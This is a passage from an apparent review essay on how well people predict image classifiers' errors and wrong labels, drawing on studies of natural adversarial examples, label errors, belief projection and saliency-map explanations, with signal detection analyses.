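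Other research supports treating a crowded scene as a sign that a classifier may fail. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds were an important reason why classifiers failed on a well-known set of difficult photographs. They tested this with object detection models, which locate objects as well as naming them, and found them much more accurate than the classifiers they were built on. *ImageNet-X* (2023) provides human annotations of pose, size, colour, lighting, partial occlusion and accompanying objects for the whole ImageNet validation set, and identifies factors associated with models' mistakes. Mayo and colleagues found that such properties had little relation to how long people need to recognise an image, so a person who looks for them deliberately may catch some failures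 that a general feeling of difficulty would miss.

The type of object may also have been a cue. About 60% of the bird photographs were trivial and fewer than 5% were impossible. For the group that includes tools and containers, the figures were 20% and 10%. Meding and colleagues do not mention matching their pairs by type of object, so an observer who assumed that birds were easier than tools could have beaten chance without judging the individual photographs. It is unclear whether anyone did this, and a layperson might well expect bird species to be harder to identify.

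### Label errors among the impossible images

An image on which every model fails may be hard, or its reference label may be wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels from Volkov and colleagues to separate these explanations. Of the images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects from the label list. Only 11% were truly "impossible", meaning that they had a correct label and showed a single object that no model could name.

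The proportion of wrong labels is probably lower among the images that Meding and colleagues call impossible, because agreement among 66 classifiers is a stricter test than agreement among 11. In one of Guo's comparisons, only four models had to fail. All four failed on 10.8% of the images, close to the 11.5% in the earlier study, and 41.4% of those images had a wrong label. The results of the follow-up experiment fit this estimate. If removing label errors reduced its smallest group, presumably the impossible images, from 100 images to 57, then 43% of that group had wrong labels.

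Meding and colleagues thought label errors had little effect on the number of impossible images, based on about 5,000 errors that a software package had identified. That is hard to accept given Guo's figures, which come from people relabelling every image.

The effect of the label errors on the observers' scores is less clear. Meding and colleagues do not mention removing mislabelled images from the pairs. The observers saw no labels, so a sharp photograph of a suspension bridge should have looked easy to them even if its reference label was "pier". If two fifths of the pairs contained a mislabelled image and the observers could only guess on those pairs, perfect judgment on the rest would have given them a score of 80%, slightly below the 81.4% they achieved. They therefore probably did better than chance on those pairs too, perhaps because crowded and unusual photographs confuse annotators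 as well as networks. In those cases the observers correctly predicted that the classifier's answer would count as wrong, but the classifier had not necessarily misread the picture.

### How researchers collected natural adversarial examples

The other study used photographs for which label errors are a smaller concern. An adversarial example is usually an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that people recognise but many classifiers get wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them in a set called ImageNet-A.

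"Natural Adversarial Examples" uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, chosen so that any confusion among them would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, such as calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. Its photographs come from the nature site iNaturalist, the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

The researchers ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common, so they kept no more than 15 photographs for each confusion. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the categories picked out clear photographs that showed only one category.

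For dragonflies, the process started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 test left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students selected 80. They could have selected hundreds more with more time, but the final set is still a small and unusual part of what people photograph.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students could label about 90% of the final images correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, although ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored around 2%, so the low score was not limited to the models used for filtering.

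The manual selection seems to have kept label errors from accumulating. Guo had one person check 200 ImageNet-A images without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images the person could judge, 10% were mislabeled, about the same proportion as in ImageNet itself. The other 60 were unclear, so the error rate remains quite uncertain.

### Predicting failures in pairs and in a stream

Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, used natural adversarial examples to test whether people without special knowledge can anticipate when machines will misclassify images. In one example, a bird's shadow leads a machine to label the image "sundial". In Experiment 1, a two-alternative forced choice, participants saw one photograph that machines misclassify and one that they classify correctly, and accurately predicted which was which. In Experiments 2 to 4, participants could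 also predict how machines would misclassify the images.

This adds to the evidence from human difficulty because people can name most natural adversarial examples, so participants could not have succeeded merely by flagging the pictures they failed to recognise. They must have noticed something else, such as an odd setting or a misleading shape. Nartker and colleagues suggest that ordinary people can sense how easy or hard a natural image is to classify.

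Participants who must choose which of two photographs will be misclassified cannot predict that the classifier will get every image right. Outside the laboratory, people are tempted to predict that, because they tend to assume that an AI system decides as they do, according to Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*.

Experiment 5 removed the comparison and showed participants photographs one at a time in a continuous stream. They still anticipated the misclassifications. This is closer to supervising a classifier at work, and Nartker and colleagues suggest that the skill could be useful to teams of people and machines. But a laboratory stream can contain far more failures than a real one, and people may become less watchful when failures are rare.

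Another risk in experiments with ImageNet-A is that, if the correctly classified photographs come from ImageNet, they may differ from the misclassified ones in style as well as difficulty. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet's validation and test sets are about 1 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either. Some of that distance reflects the oddities that make the images difficult, but some may come from the different source websites and the manual selection. A participant could learn to recognise these latter differences without any insight into classifiers.

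### The images in between

Hendrycks and colleagues state that they kept only the hardest images for ImageNet-A and ignored those of intermediate difficulty, which Meding and colleagues also left out of their pairs.

The images between trivial and impossible matter because they contain most of the errors. The 11 models in the study by Meding and colleagues misclassified 31.1% of the images on average. Impossible images account for roughly a third of those errors and trivial images for at most about an eighth, so the images in between must account for between half and two thirds of an average model's errors.

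The same figures show how much the choice of pairs could have raised the scores. If a researcher randomly paired an image that one of these models gets wrong with one that it gets right, only a fifth to a quarter of the pairs would combine an impossible image with a trivial one. If people chose correctly in 81.4% of those impossible-trivial pairs and guessed in all the others, they would be right about 57% of the time overall. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, compared with 1.26 for the pairs that Meding and colleagues used.

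The true figure is probably higher than 57%, because people's difficulty rises gradually with a classifier's error rate. Ho-Phuoc's counts, which covered every image in a test set, gave a d′ of 1.0 to 1.2. However, those counts used six people's answers and the correct labels, which one person looking at one photograph doesn't have.

Better judgment of difficulty would also not let people predict every failure. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency between many pairs of models fell close to zero. Some of that fall was inevitable, since they had removed the images on which the models agreed most. To the extent that the fall is real, failures on the remaining images depend on the particular model, so a forecaster would have to know something about the model itself, not just whether a photograph looks tricky.

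### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of either study with current vision-language models. Meding and colleagues used models from 2021 or earlier, and the natural adversarial examples were selected using a network from 2015. Newer models soon labelled some of those photographs correctly. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, labelled 28.2% of ImageNet-A correctly in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Li and colleagues reached 53.95% with one of their detection models.

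Guo's results indicate more directly how much these changes could affect a human forecast. Of 66 older classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, at least 50 failed on each of 5,735 validation images. Guo tested 36 other models, which had learned from image captions or from much larger collections, on the same images, and they were right 22% of the time. For 444 of the images, two independent relabelling projects had confirmed that the label was correct and that no other listed object was present. The 36 models were right 44% of the time on those images, so someone who correctly forecast that the older classifiers would fail on them would have been wrong that often in making the same forecast for the other models.

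## Experiments asking which wrong label the classifier will give

People can sometimes predict that a classifier will fail on a photograph just by noticing that the photograph is odd, but this isn't enough to predict which wrong label the classifier will give. For example, someone might find a picture of a straw beach umbrella unusual without guessing that a classifier could label it a broom.

Nartker and colleagues tested this harder kind of prediction in Experiments 2 to 4 of *When will AI misclassify?*, using natural adversarial examples. Their illustrations include the umbrella and a bird whose shadow leads a machine to answer "sundial". Participants again chose between two options and succeeded in all three experiments. Nartker and colleagues conclude that people do more than recognise an image as untypical. A photograph is equally odd whichever wrong label is proposed, so participants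 must have used a more specific cue, such as the shadow or the bristly look of the straw.

How much such a result shows depends on the competing option, which psychologists call a foil. For an image of a bird and its shadow, "sundial" is easy to pick over "trombone" but much harder over "birdhouse", which also suits the scene. Two of the three researchers had faced the problem of choosing foils in an earlier study, and their critics made it the main issue in a long dispute.

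### Thinking like a machine

The earlier study, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), consisted of eight online experiments with 1,800 people. It used images that other researchers had designed to fool classifiers, many of them abstract patterns that a classifier confidently labels as real objects. Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers". In all but one experiment, participants had to "think like a machine" and guess which answer it had given.

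Experiment 1 used 48 patterns and the labels that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had given them. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Each of 200 participants saw every pattern once, with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from those of the other 47 patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 45 of the 48 patterns, most people picked AlexNet's label.

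Zhou and Firestone saw that a very superficial match could produce this result. A person might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for the golden blob only because bagels are also orange-yellow. In Experiment 2 they therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the blob. In Experiment 3a they offered all 48 labels at once.

They reported the average agreement with the machine only for Experiment 1. For the others, they reported how many participants agreed with it more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 91%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the averages from the same data:

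| Images | Options | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | AlexNet's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | AlexNet's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, giving one's own answer | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight images to match to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
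| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | The machine's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | The machine's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

### Two ways of counting agreement

Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants in the first 48-label task agreed with AlexNet at above-chance rates, while the average participant agreed with it on only 10% of the images. These figures are consistent because guessing produces one match in 48 on average, so participants with two matches counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of a group who couldn't see the images would also count as above chance. Across the two 48-label experiments, none of the 335 participants matched AlexNet on half of the images.

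Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published the review with their reply. Firestone argued that counting participants was a fair way to answer the original question of whether the images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", as their creators had written. If 95% of dieters lose even a little weight, the diet is not totally ineffective. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the count can show whether agreement exceeds chance, but said it cannot show how strong the agreement is. The average is the better figure for anyone who wants to rely on human predictions, because they need to know how often those predictions are right.

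Agreement varied widely between images. In the first 48-label task, it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns, and AlexNet's label was the most popular human answer for only 12. One pattern with high agreement was labelled "chainlink fence" and looks like one. Another, labelled "computer keyboard", contains rows of rectangles, which people could connect with a keyboard but also with other things. Firestone objected to the claim by Dujmović and colleagues that a "subset" of images drove the agreement, since agreement was above chance for the other 27 patterns, which are a majority, and for 41 of 48 in the two-label task. The two descriptions are compatible, because people had some idea of the machine's label for most patterns and a good idea for only a few.

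In an earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) offered people ten labels for each of ten patterns from the same set. Agreement with the classifier ranged from 5% for one pattern to 59% for another, although the classifier was more than 99% confident about all ten. Random guessing would give 10% agreement.

Pooling many people's answers helps somewhat. In Zhou and Firestone's 48-label task, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. A group could therefore produce a useful shortlist of likely errors even though its members usually did not choose AlexNet's label.

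### How the foils change the score

Dujmović and colleagues tested the effect of foils directly. They took ten of the 48 patterns and offered four labels for each, so guessing would score 25%. One group of 100 people saw the classifier's label with three random labels from the original set. Another group of 100 saw it with three labels that the researchers had picked because the objects named shared some visible feature with the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, these foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

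People chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time with random foils and 28.5% of the time, only just above chance, with look-alike foils. The patterns and the machine's labels were the same in both groups.

Participants could get scores like these by elimination. Someone who rules out two of four labels and guesses between the other two will be right half the time, and someone who narrows 48 labels down to ten will be right 10% of the time. Neither needs to know which of the remaining labels the machine would give. If all the foils fit the image about as well as the machine's label does, participants can't rule any out, and their scores fall to chance.

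Signal detection theory helps to separate the effect of more foils from the effect of better ones. Suppose that each label gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the image, that this impression is stronger on average for the machine's label, and that the participant picks the label with the strongest impression. The 74% in the two-label task then corresponds to a d′ of about 0.92, where d′ measures how well people distinguish the machine's label from other labels, not failures from successes. The same d′ would give a score of about 52% with four labels and 12% with 48, close to the 50% and 10% that participants achieved. Most of the drop from 74% to 10% is therefore expected from the longer list, and people may have judged each label about as well as they did in the two-label task.

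The number of labels doesn't explain the drop to 28.5%, since both groups had four. That score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.13, which would give only 54% in a two-label task. AlexNet's second choices fall between the random labels and the look-alikes, with a d′ of about 0.42. Dujmović and colleagues point out that a classifier with over 99% confidence in its first choice has almost none in its second, so the second choice is not necessarily the label that people find most tempting.

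Firestone's main objection to the look-alike foils was that the researchers had picked labels they themselves thought fit the images, and had then found that other people agreed. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged this risk and said they did not claim that people would perform at chance with all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They later ran a similar experiment with 20 new images. At least nine out of ten networks had given each image the same label. This time they based the foils on labels that 20 other people had suggested for the images. Participants chose the networks' label more often than chance when the foils were random, but less often than chance when the foils were based on people's suggestions.

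That does not fully answer the objection, since people will naturally prefer labels that other people suggested. It does show that people's best guess for these images is usually not the machine's label, and that the label is no easier for people to guess when networks agree on it. Forecasters who had to name the error without a list might be drawn to their own best guesses instead, so the random-foil scores probably overestimate how well people can do this.

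The longer list alone would make the task very hard. If d′ stayed at 0.92, people choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels would pick the machine's label about 1.4% of the time, which is 14 times the rate for guessing but of little practical use. The estimate is rough because it treats every image as equally easy and assumes the other labels resemble the random foils.

### Images on which people do no better than chance

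For some images, people cannot identify the classifier's label even when the alternatives are chosen at random. Dujmović and colleagues made new images that look like coloured static, which AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled with over 99% confidence. They showed 200 participants three of these images at a time, along with a label and five photographs of the object it names, and asked which image matched the label. Participants agreed with the classifier about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Agreement was not reliably above chance for any single image.

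In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, by contrast, participants matched the images to labels at more than twice the rate expected by chance. Those images came from a different procedure and often have a small object-like shape near the centre that is visible on a close look. People's ability to predict a classifier's label therefore varies even among images that look equally meaningless at first.

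Agreement also varies among images with the same label. Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick out the most and least recognisable of five patterns for each of ten categories. A new group then tried to pick the classifier's label for each pattern from four options, three of them chosen at random. This group did far better than chance on the most recognisable patterns and worse than chance on the least recognisable, although the classifier was equally confident about both. In their reply to Firestone, Dujmović and colleagues cite two patterns labelled "tile roof", for which agreement was 75% and about 17%. Firestone answered that anyone who deliberately selects the least recognisable images will find some that people can't decipher, and that Zhou and Firestone had predicted such a mixture. This is fair, but the mixture is still a problem for forecasting, because someone who correctly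 guesses one "tile roof" error has little reason to expect success on the next.

The two sides agree on more of the evidence than their papers' titles suggest. Dujmović and colleagues accept that average agreement was above chance in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, and Firestone accepts that it was at chance for the new static images. They disagree about what this implies for human and machine vision. Firestone suspects that people fail on the static images because their eyes cannot pick up what the network uses, while Dujmović and colleagues think that networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore. Under either explanation, people would be unable to predict the label.

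### Predicting the machine or choosing the best fit

Zhou and Firestone's two 48-label experiments used the same patterns and labels. In one, participants guessed the machine's answer, and in the other they gave their own answer to "What is this?" Agreement with AlexNet was 10.1% in the first and 10.0% in the second. Trying to think like a machine therefore seems to have added nothing to people's ordinary sense of which label fits best.

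Zhou and Firestone argue that the classifier also just picks the best-fitting label from its list. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a standard classifier cannot express that difference. On this view, participants could sensibly predict the classifier's answer by choosing the label that fit best, without a theory of how the classifier works. This method fails when the classifier's best-fitting label differs from the person's, as it did with the look-alike foils.

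Abstract patterns also make the task unusually simple, because they have no correct label to distract people. To predict how a classifier will mislabel a photograph of a subway train, a person has to disregard the label that fits best, "subway train". Three of Zhou and Firestone's experiments used images that have a correct label. People did well on photographs with an altered corner, one of which led a network to call a subway train a milk can. However, the altered corner sometimes contained what looked like a miniature picture of the wrong object, so people could name what they saw there. They did less well on the 3D objects, where the only clue was a faint texture.

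Participants did only slightly better than chance on the handwritten digits. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post on the same data, found that they tended to answer "8" whatever the network's answer was. Only 15% of them did reliably better than chance.

Participants in these experiments never had to decide whether the machine would fail. The instructions had already told them that its answers were surprising, and the options did not offer a choice between the machine's label and the true one. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' participants, who guessed ResNet-50's labels with and without saliency maps (overlays marking the parts of an image that most affected the output), always had the true label as an option.

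A choice between two options can also reveal sensitivities that people would never express unprompted. Google DeepMind (2024) describes experiments in which people saw two copies of one photograph, with tiny changes that made a network label one copy "truck" and the other "cat". When asked which copy was more cat-like, people chose the one altered towards "cat" more than half the time. They were comparing pictures, not predicting the network's label, and nothing suggests that they could have named "cat" as the likely error from that copy alone.

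Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue from experiments with distorted speech that studies can underestimate how much human and machine perception overlap if they count only what people can report explicitly. That is a good reason to use forced choices when comparing the two. But knowledge that people can't report explicitly is useful for forecasting only if someone gives them the right options to choose from.

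Someone supervising a classifier has to predict first that it will fail and then which wrong label it will give. Person B in the earlier example detected 60% of a classifier's errors. If B also correctly predicted the classifier's wrong label for one in ten of those, about the rate in the 48-label task, B would have predicted both the failure and the label for 6% of the errors. All the networks in the two studies were convolutional classifiers with fixed lists of labels. A vision-language model that answers in free text has no such list, so a forecaster has no options to choose from unless the user supplies them.

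## Why people expect a classifier to see what they see

When people predict which label a classifier will give an image, they usually choose the correct one if it is among the options, even for images the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute this to belief projection, in which people expect the classifier to give the same answer they would.

### From one's own label to the machine's

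In one trial, a photograph showed a barn with a weathervane, and the two options were "barn" and "flagpole". Someone who projects labels the picture "barn" themselves, assumes the classifier will label it the same way, and so predicts "barn". The classifier answered "flagpole", and a saliency map suggested that the weathervane had affected this answer more than the building. The person has no reason to suspect this, because the barn is obvious to them.

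People who assume a classifier sees what they see doubt it only when they feel unsure of their own answer. Someone who knows dogs well can tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier and expects the classifier to do the same, while someone who knows little about dogs hesitates between the two and is more willing to believe the classifier could get it wrong.

People treat each other in much the same way. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, draw on psychological research showing that when people know nothing specific about someone's preferences or beliefs, they first assume that these resemble their own. The theory applies this to classifiers and adds an account of how people change their minds when they see a saliency map. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

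P(label | image, map) ∝ P(label | image) × P(map | label, image)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the person thinks each label is before seeing the map, which comes from projection. The second term is high when the map resembles the one the person would have drawn to justify that label. People therefore project both their answer and their reasons for it. In one example, people expected ResNet-50 to answer "toaster", but after seeing the map they correctly expected "quill".

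To test the theory, the researchers had one group of people mark the parts of 89 images that mattered for the true label, and another group mark the parts that mattered for an alternative label. They used these markings to predict how well a separate group, who saw the saliency maps, would anticipate ResNet-50's answers. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.86 across the images, and the full formula did better than its first term alone. However, the researchers took the first term from the predictions of people who had seen no maps, without asking anyone for their own labels. The result is therefore better evidence for how people revise a prediction than for how they first make it.

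### A mistake or a useful first guess

This habit is an example of what Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, calls cognitive anthropomorphism, the expectation that an AI system's intelligence works like human intelligence. Earlier researchers had argued that people treat computers as social beings, and Mueller extends this idea to how people expect computers to think. Mueller considers the expectation common and frequently wrong.

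Labels are a simple example. People usually name things at a middle level of detail, saying "pliers" rather than "tool" or "needle-nose pliers". ImageNet's list has more than 100 kinds of dog but no label "dog", so a classifier given a picture of an unfamiliar dog has to return a specific breed. An answer such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" can make the classifier seem more precise than it is, because a person who gave that answer would probably know about dogs. People may also underestimate how badly blur can affect a classifier, because they can often tell that a blurred shape is a person.

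Mueller proposes three ways to reduce such misunderstandings: building classifiers that behave more as people expect, teaching users where a classifier fails, and designing better explanations. The article is a commentary that compares research on human categorisation with the behaviour of image classifiers. It does not measure how often users make the assumption or how many errors they miss because of it.

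Other researchers see more value in projection. Mueller notes that in 2019 Bos and colleagues described an "effective anthropomorphism", in which users get a good first mental model of a machine by assuming it thinks as people do. Zhou and Firestone found that participants matched AlexNet's labels just as often when they gave their own answers as when they guessed the machine's. They likewise concluded that human intuition is a more reliable guide to machine misclassification than researchers had thought.

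Both views can be right, because they concern different predictions. A person's own answer is an excellent guess at the label a good classifier will give an ordinary photograph. But it doesn't help them anticipate errors unless they happen to feel unsure about the images the classifier gets wrong.

### Predictions without explanations

In a 2021 experiment, Yang and colleagues measured how often people detect errors when nothing prompts them to think differently. They analysed the answers of 631 people recruited through Amazon's online labour market. The instructions described a robot that classified images but sometimes made mistakes. Each participant saw 150 images, one at a time, and chose which of two labels the robot would give, without receiving feedback.

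The robot was a ResNet-50 whose last layer the researchers had replaced with a statistical model, which they needed to choose explanations. This made it less accurate than a normal ResNet-50, and it was right only 52.9% of the time with all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The experiment used 100 categories. Half were chosen from those that were easiest or hardest for the classifier, and the other half from those it tended to confuse with the first half.

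The classifier had labelled 50 of the 150 images correctly and 100 incorrectly. The two options for each image were the true label and a wrong one, so choosing the true label always meant predicting that the classifier had been right. The wrong option was the classifier's own label if it had made an error, and otherwise a label it often confused with the true one.

Yang and colleagues compared their participants with three imaginary forecasters. One guesses at random, one knows exactly what the classifier will do, and one always recognises the image and projects that answer onto the classifier. The table also includes the participants who saw a full explanation, consisting of example images and saliency maps:

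| Forecaster | Correct answers predicted | Errors predicted | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Projecting | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 76 people, no explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| 66 people, full explanation | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people's overall fidelity was no better than chance, but their answers were not random. They predicted most of the classifier's correct answers and missed two thirds of its errors, which is closer to the projecting forecaster than to either of the others. They chose the true label on about 73% of all trials. The 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues found the same percentage with a different set of images, 30 that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly and 59 that it had labelled incorrectly.

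A person who recognised every image and always chose the wrong label would have had a fidelity of 67%, well above that of either group of participants. But the participants knew only that the robot "sometimes" made mistakes, and without feedback they could not discover how common errors were. They had little reason to change their expectations, so their reluctance to predict failure was reasonable, even though it lowered their scores.

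Seven other people judged how familiar the labels were by saying, for each pair, whether they thought they could match pictures to the right label. When the labels were more familiar, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. This is consistent with projection, because familiarity made participants more confident of the true label and so more likely to expect the classifier to choose it.

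### Projection or trust in the machine

The same results could arise without projection. Someone who thinks the picture shows a barn, and that classifiers are usually right, might predict "barn" without assuming that the classifier sees anything as they do. With only two labels to choose from, this person and one who projects give the same answers.

Participants' own mistakes also complicate the results. Yang and colleagues did not ask people for their own labels and assumed that these were generally correct. But a person who confuses two breeds of terrier may choose the wrong label while expecting the classifier to be right, and this counts as a prediction of failure. Projection alone would produce the scores in the table if people would have mislabelled about 15% of the images that the classifier got right and 33% of those it got wrong. Such rates are implausible for barns and flagpoles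 but less so for similar breeds of dog. Some of the classifier's supposed errors may also have been errors in the reference labels. A person who recognised the object in such an image and expected the classifier to do the same would have seemed to predict a failure.

Glasgow and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by asking participants whether each photograph was about baseball before they predicted the classifier's answer. Those who saw only the photographs nearly always labelled them correctly. They averaged 12.0 correct predictions in the first block, but would have made about 14 if they had always predicted that the classifier would agree with them. They must therefore have predicted failure on at least two images per block, and those predictions were wrong more often than right. These participants knew the classifier could make mistakes and learned its answer after every trial,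 which may have made them less likely than the people in Yang and colleagues' experiment to assume it would see what they saw.

A classifier can also influence how people see an image. Glasgow and colleagues showed some participants each target photograph with four others that were close to it by the classifier's internal measurements. They had chosen the targets so that these neighbours often belonged to the other category. Participants labelled 98.9% of the targets correctly before they saw any neighbours, but 92.4% and 93.4% in the two blocks with neighbours. For one photograph, 56% of those who saw the neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99% of those who saw it alone. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people may "mechanomorphize" themselves, beginning to see as the machine does. The extra pictures may also have confused them. Either way, people's own answers changed, so they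 were no longer a fixed starting point for predicting the classifier's.

Questions without a right answer make it easier to separate projection from trust. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*) asked 300 people to make nine economic choices and then predict the average choice that an AI chatbot, GPT-4o, would make for a user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. Newer OpenAI models have since replaced GPT-4o. When people could give a stranger some of their 100 tokens, they gave 27 on average. They predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

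People also projected their individual preferences. For each extra token a person gave to the stranger, their prediction for GPT-4o was about 0.35 tokens higher. The tendency was about as strong in a later experiment, in which 300 other people predicted human choices. The tendency did not clearly weaken with experience of generative AI. Trust in the machine cannot easily explain these differences, although some people may think their own choice is the sensible one and a good adviser would agree. The experiment did not involve pictures, and nobody appears to have repeated Yang and colleagues' image task with a current vision-language model.

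### What the explanations changed

Yang and colleagues divided their participants among 15 conditions to test whether explanations would weaken projection. The labels were either real names or "Category A" and "Category B". Participants saw helpful example images, random ones or none. They also saw saliency maps in colour, maps that blurred the less important parts of the image, or no maps. These options make 18 combinations, but the researchers left out the three with neither real names nor examples, because participants could only have guessed.

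Each set of examples contained two images for each label. The researchers chose them by a method called Bayesian teaching, in which software simulates a learner and looks for examples that would lead this learner to the classifier's answer. The simulated learner's chance of reaching that answer is

fit to the examples of the classifier's label / (fit to those examples + fit to the examples of the other label)

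This chance was above 80% for helpful examples and spread evenly between 0 and 100% for random ones. The researchers made the saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that ResNet-50 relied on, by masking the image in 1,000 random ways and measuring how strongly the model still predicted the label.

With real labels, helpful examples and maps, people predicted 44.0% of the errors, compared with 32.5% without explanations, but they predicted fewer of the correct answers, 78.9% compared with 85.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved fidelity by weakening projection. This fits the finding that familiarity had less influence on people who saw maps.

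But the maps weakened projection without seeming to improve judgment. Across all conditions, they made people less likely to choose the true label, whether the classifier was right or wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, the drop was 0.56 log-odds for correct answers and 0.43 for errors. Log-odds allow a fair comparison between high and low percentages. The maps seem to have made people more suspicious of the classifier in general, rather than of its errors in particular.

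Helpful examples made people better than random examples did at predicting when the classifier would be correct, but had no clear effect on how well they predicted its errors. The examples helped most when the categories were unfamiliar, probably because they showed people what the labels meant.

Greater suspicion raised overall fidelity because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the test images. If people predicted errors and correct answers as accurately as they did in the experiment, the full explanation would improve fidelity only for classifiers that are wrong on more than about 36% of images. For a classifier that is wrong on 10%, it would lower fidelity from 80% to 75%. Someone who recognised every image and always expected that classifier to agree would score 90%.

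Another reason not to treat the explained group's score as foresight is that the explanations contained clues to the classifier's answer. The researchers needed that answer to choose the helpful examples and make the maps. A person who has to judge an image before the classifier has processed it cannot have such explanations.

### Why other experiments found better foresight

Missing two thirds of a classifier's errors seems hard to square with the observers in the study by Meding and colleagues, who picked the easier of two photographs 81.4% of the time. Signal detection theory puts the two results on one scale. In Yang and colleagues' task, the detection rate without explanations was 32.5%. The false alarm rate was 14.7%, the share of correct answers that people failed to predict. From these two rates:

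d′ = z(0.325) − z(0.147) = −0.45 + 1.05 = 0.60

The criterion c, which is positive when people are reluctant to predict failure, comes to 0.75. The same calculation for the full explanation gives a d′ of 0.65 and a c of 0.48. The last column below converts each d′ into the score that it would produce in a comparison of two images:

| Group | d′ | c | Two-image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, no explanation | 0.60 | 0.75 | 66% |
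| Yang and colleagues, full explanation | 0.65 | 0.48 | 68% |
| Meding and colleagues | 1.26 | none | 81.4% |

People in Yang and colleagues' experiment therefore had some ability to tell errors from correct answers, though only about half as much as Meding and colleagues' observers. Because they were reluctant to predict failure, they detected fewer errors than this ability allowed. With the same d′ and no bias toward either prediction, they would have detected about 62% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 38%. The explanations mostly reduced this reluctance and hardly changed d′.

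Reluctance to predict errors would also have made better judges miss many of them. Someone with a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.75 would detect only about 45% of errors, with a false alarm rate of 8%. By this estimate, the criterion explains more of the missed errors than the difference in d′ does. People can sense that one image is riskier than another and still expect the classifier to get both right. This bias affects judgments of single images but not comparisons between two. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that such biases are especially common when a task is difficult and people are unsure.

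These calculations are rough, partly because they use group averages. When people have different criteria, averaging their rates usually makes d′ look too small. The reluctant and the readier versions of Person B each have a d′ of 1.0, but their average rates, 55% and 28%, give a d′ of 0.7. The people who saw no explanations had fairly similar scores, so averaging probably distorts their d′ only a little. Those who saw the full explanation varied much more, so the explanation may have improved their judgment by more than the change from 0.60 to 0.65 suggests.

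The studies also used different images. Meding and colleagues used only the easiest and hardest photographs, while Yang and colleagues sampled the errors of a single classifier, many of which may have been specific to it. Most of Meding and colleagues' observers knew something about convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues recruited general online workers and paid them $2.50 for 150 judgments.

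The two studies are also harder to compare because Yang and colleagues showed participants labels, while Meding and colleagues did not. In Yang and colleagues' task, participants saw the true label and one alternative. When the classifier was wrong, the alternative was its actual answer, and when it was right, the alternative was a commonly confused category. An actual answer is more likely to suit the particular picture, as "flagpole" suited the barn with a weathervane. Some people may have chosen it for that reason alone, which would raise d′ even if they had no sense of which images the classifier was likely to get wrong.

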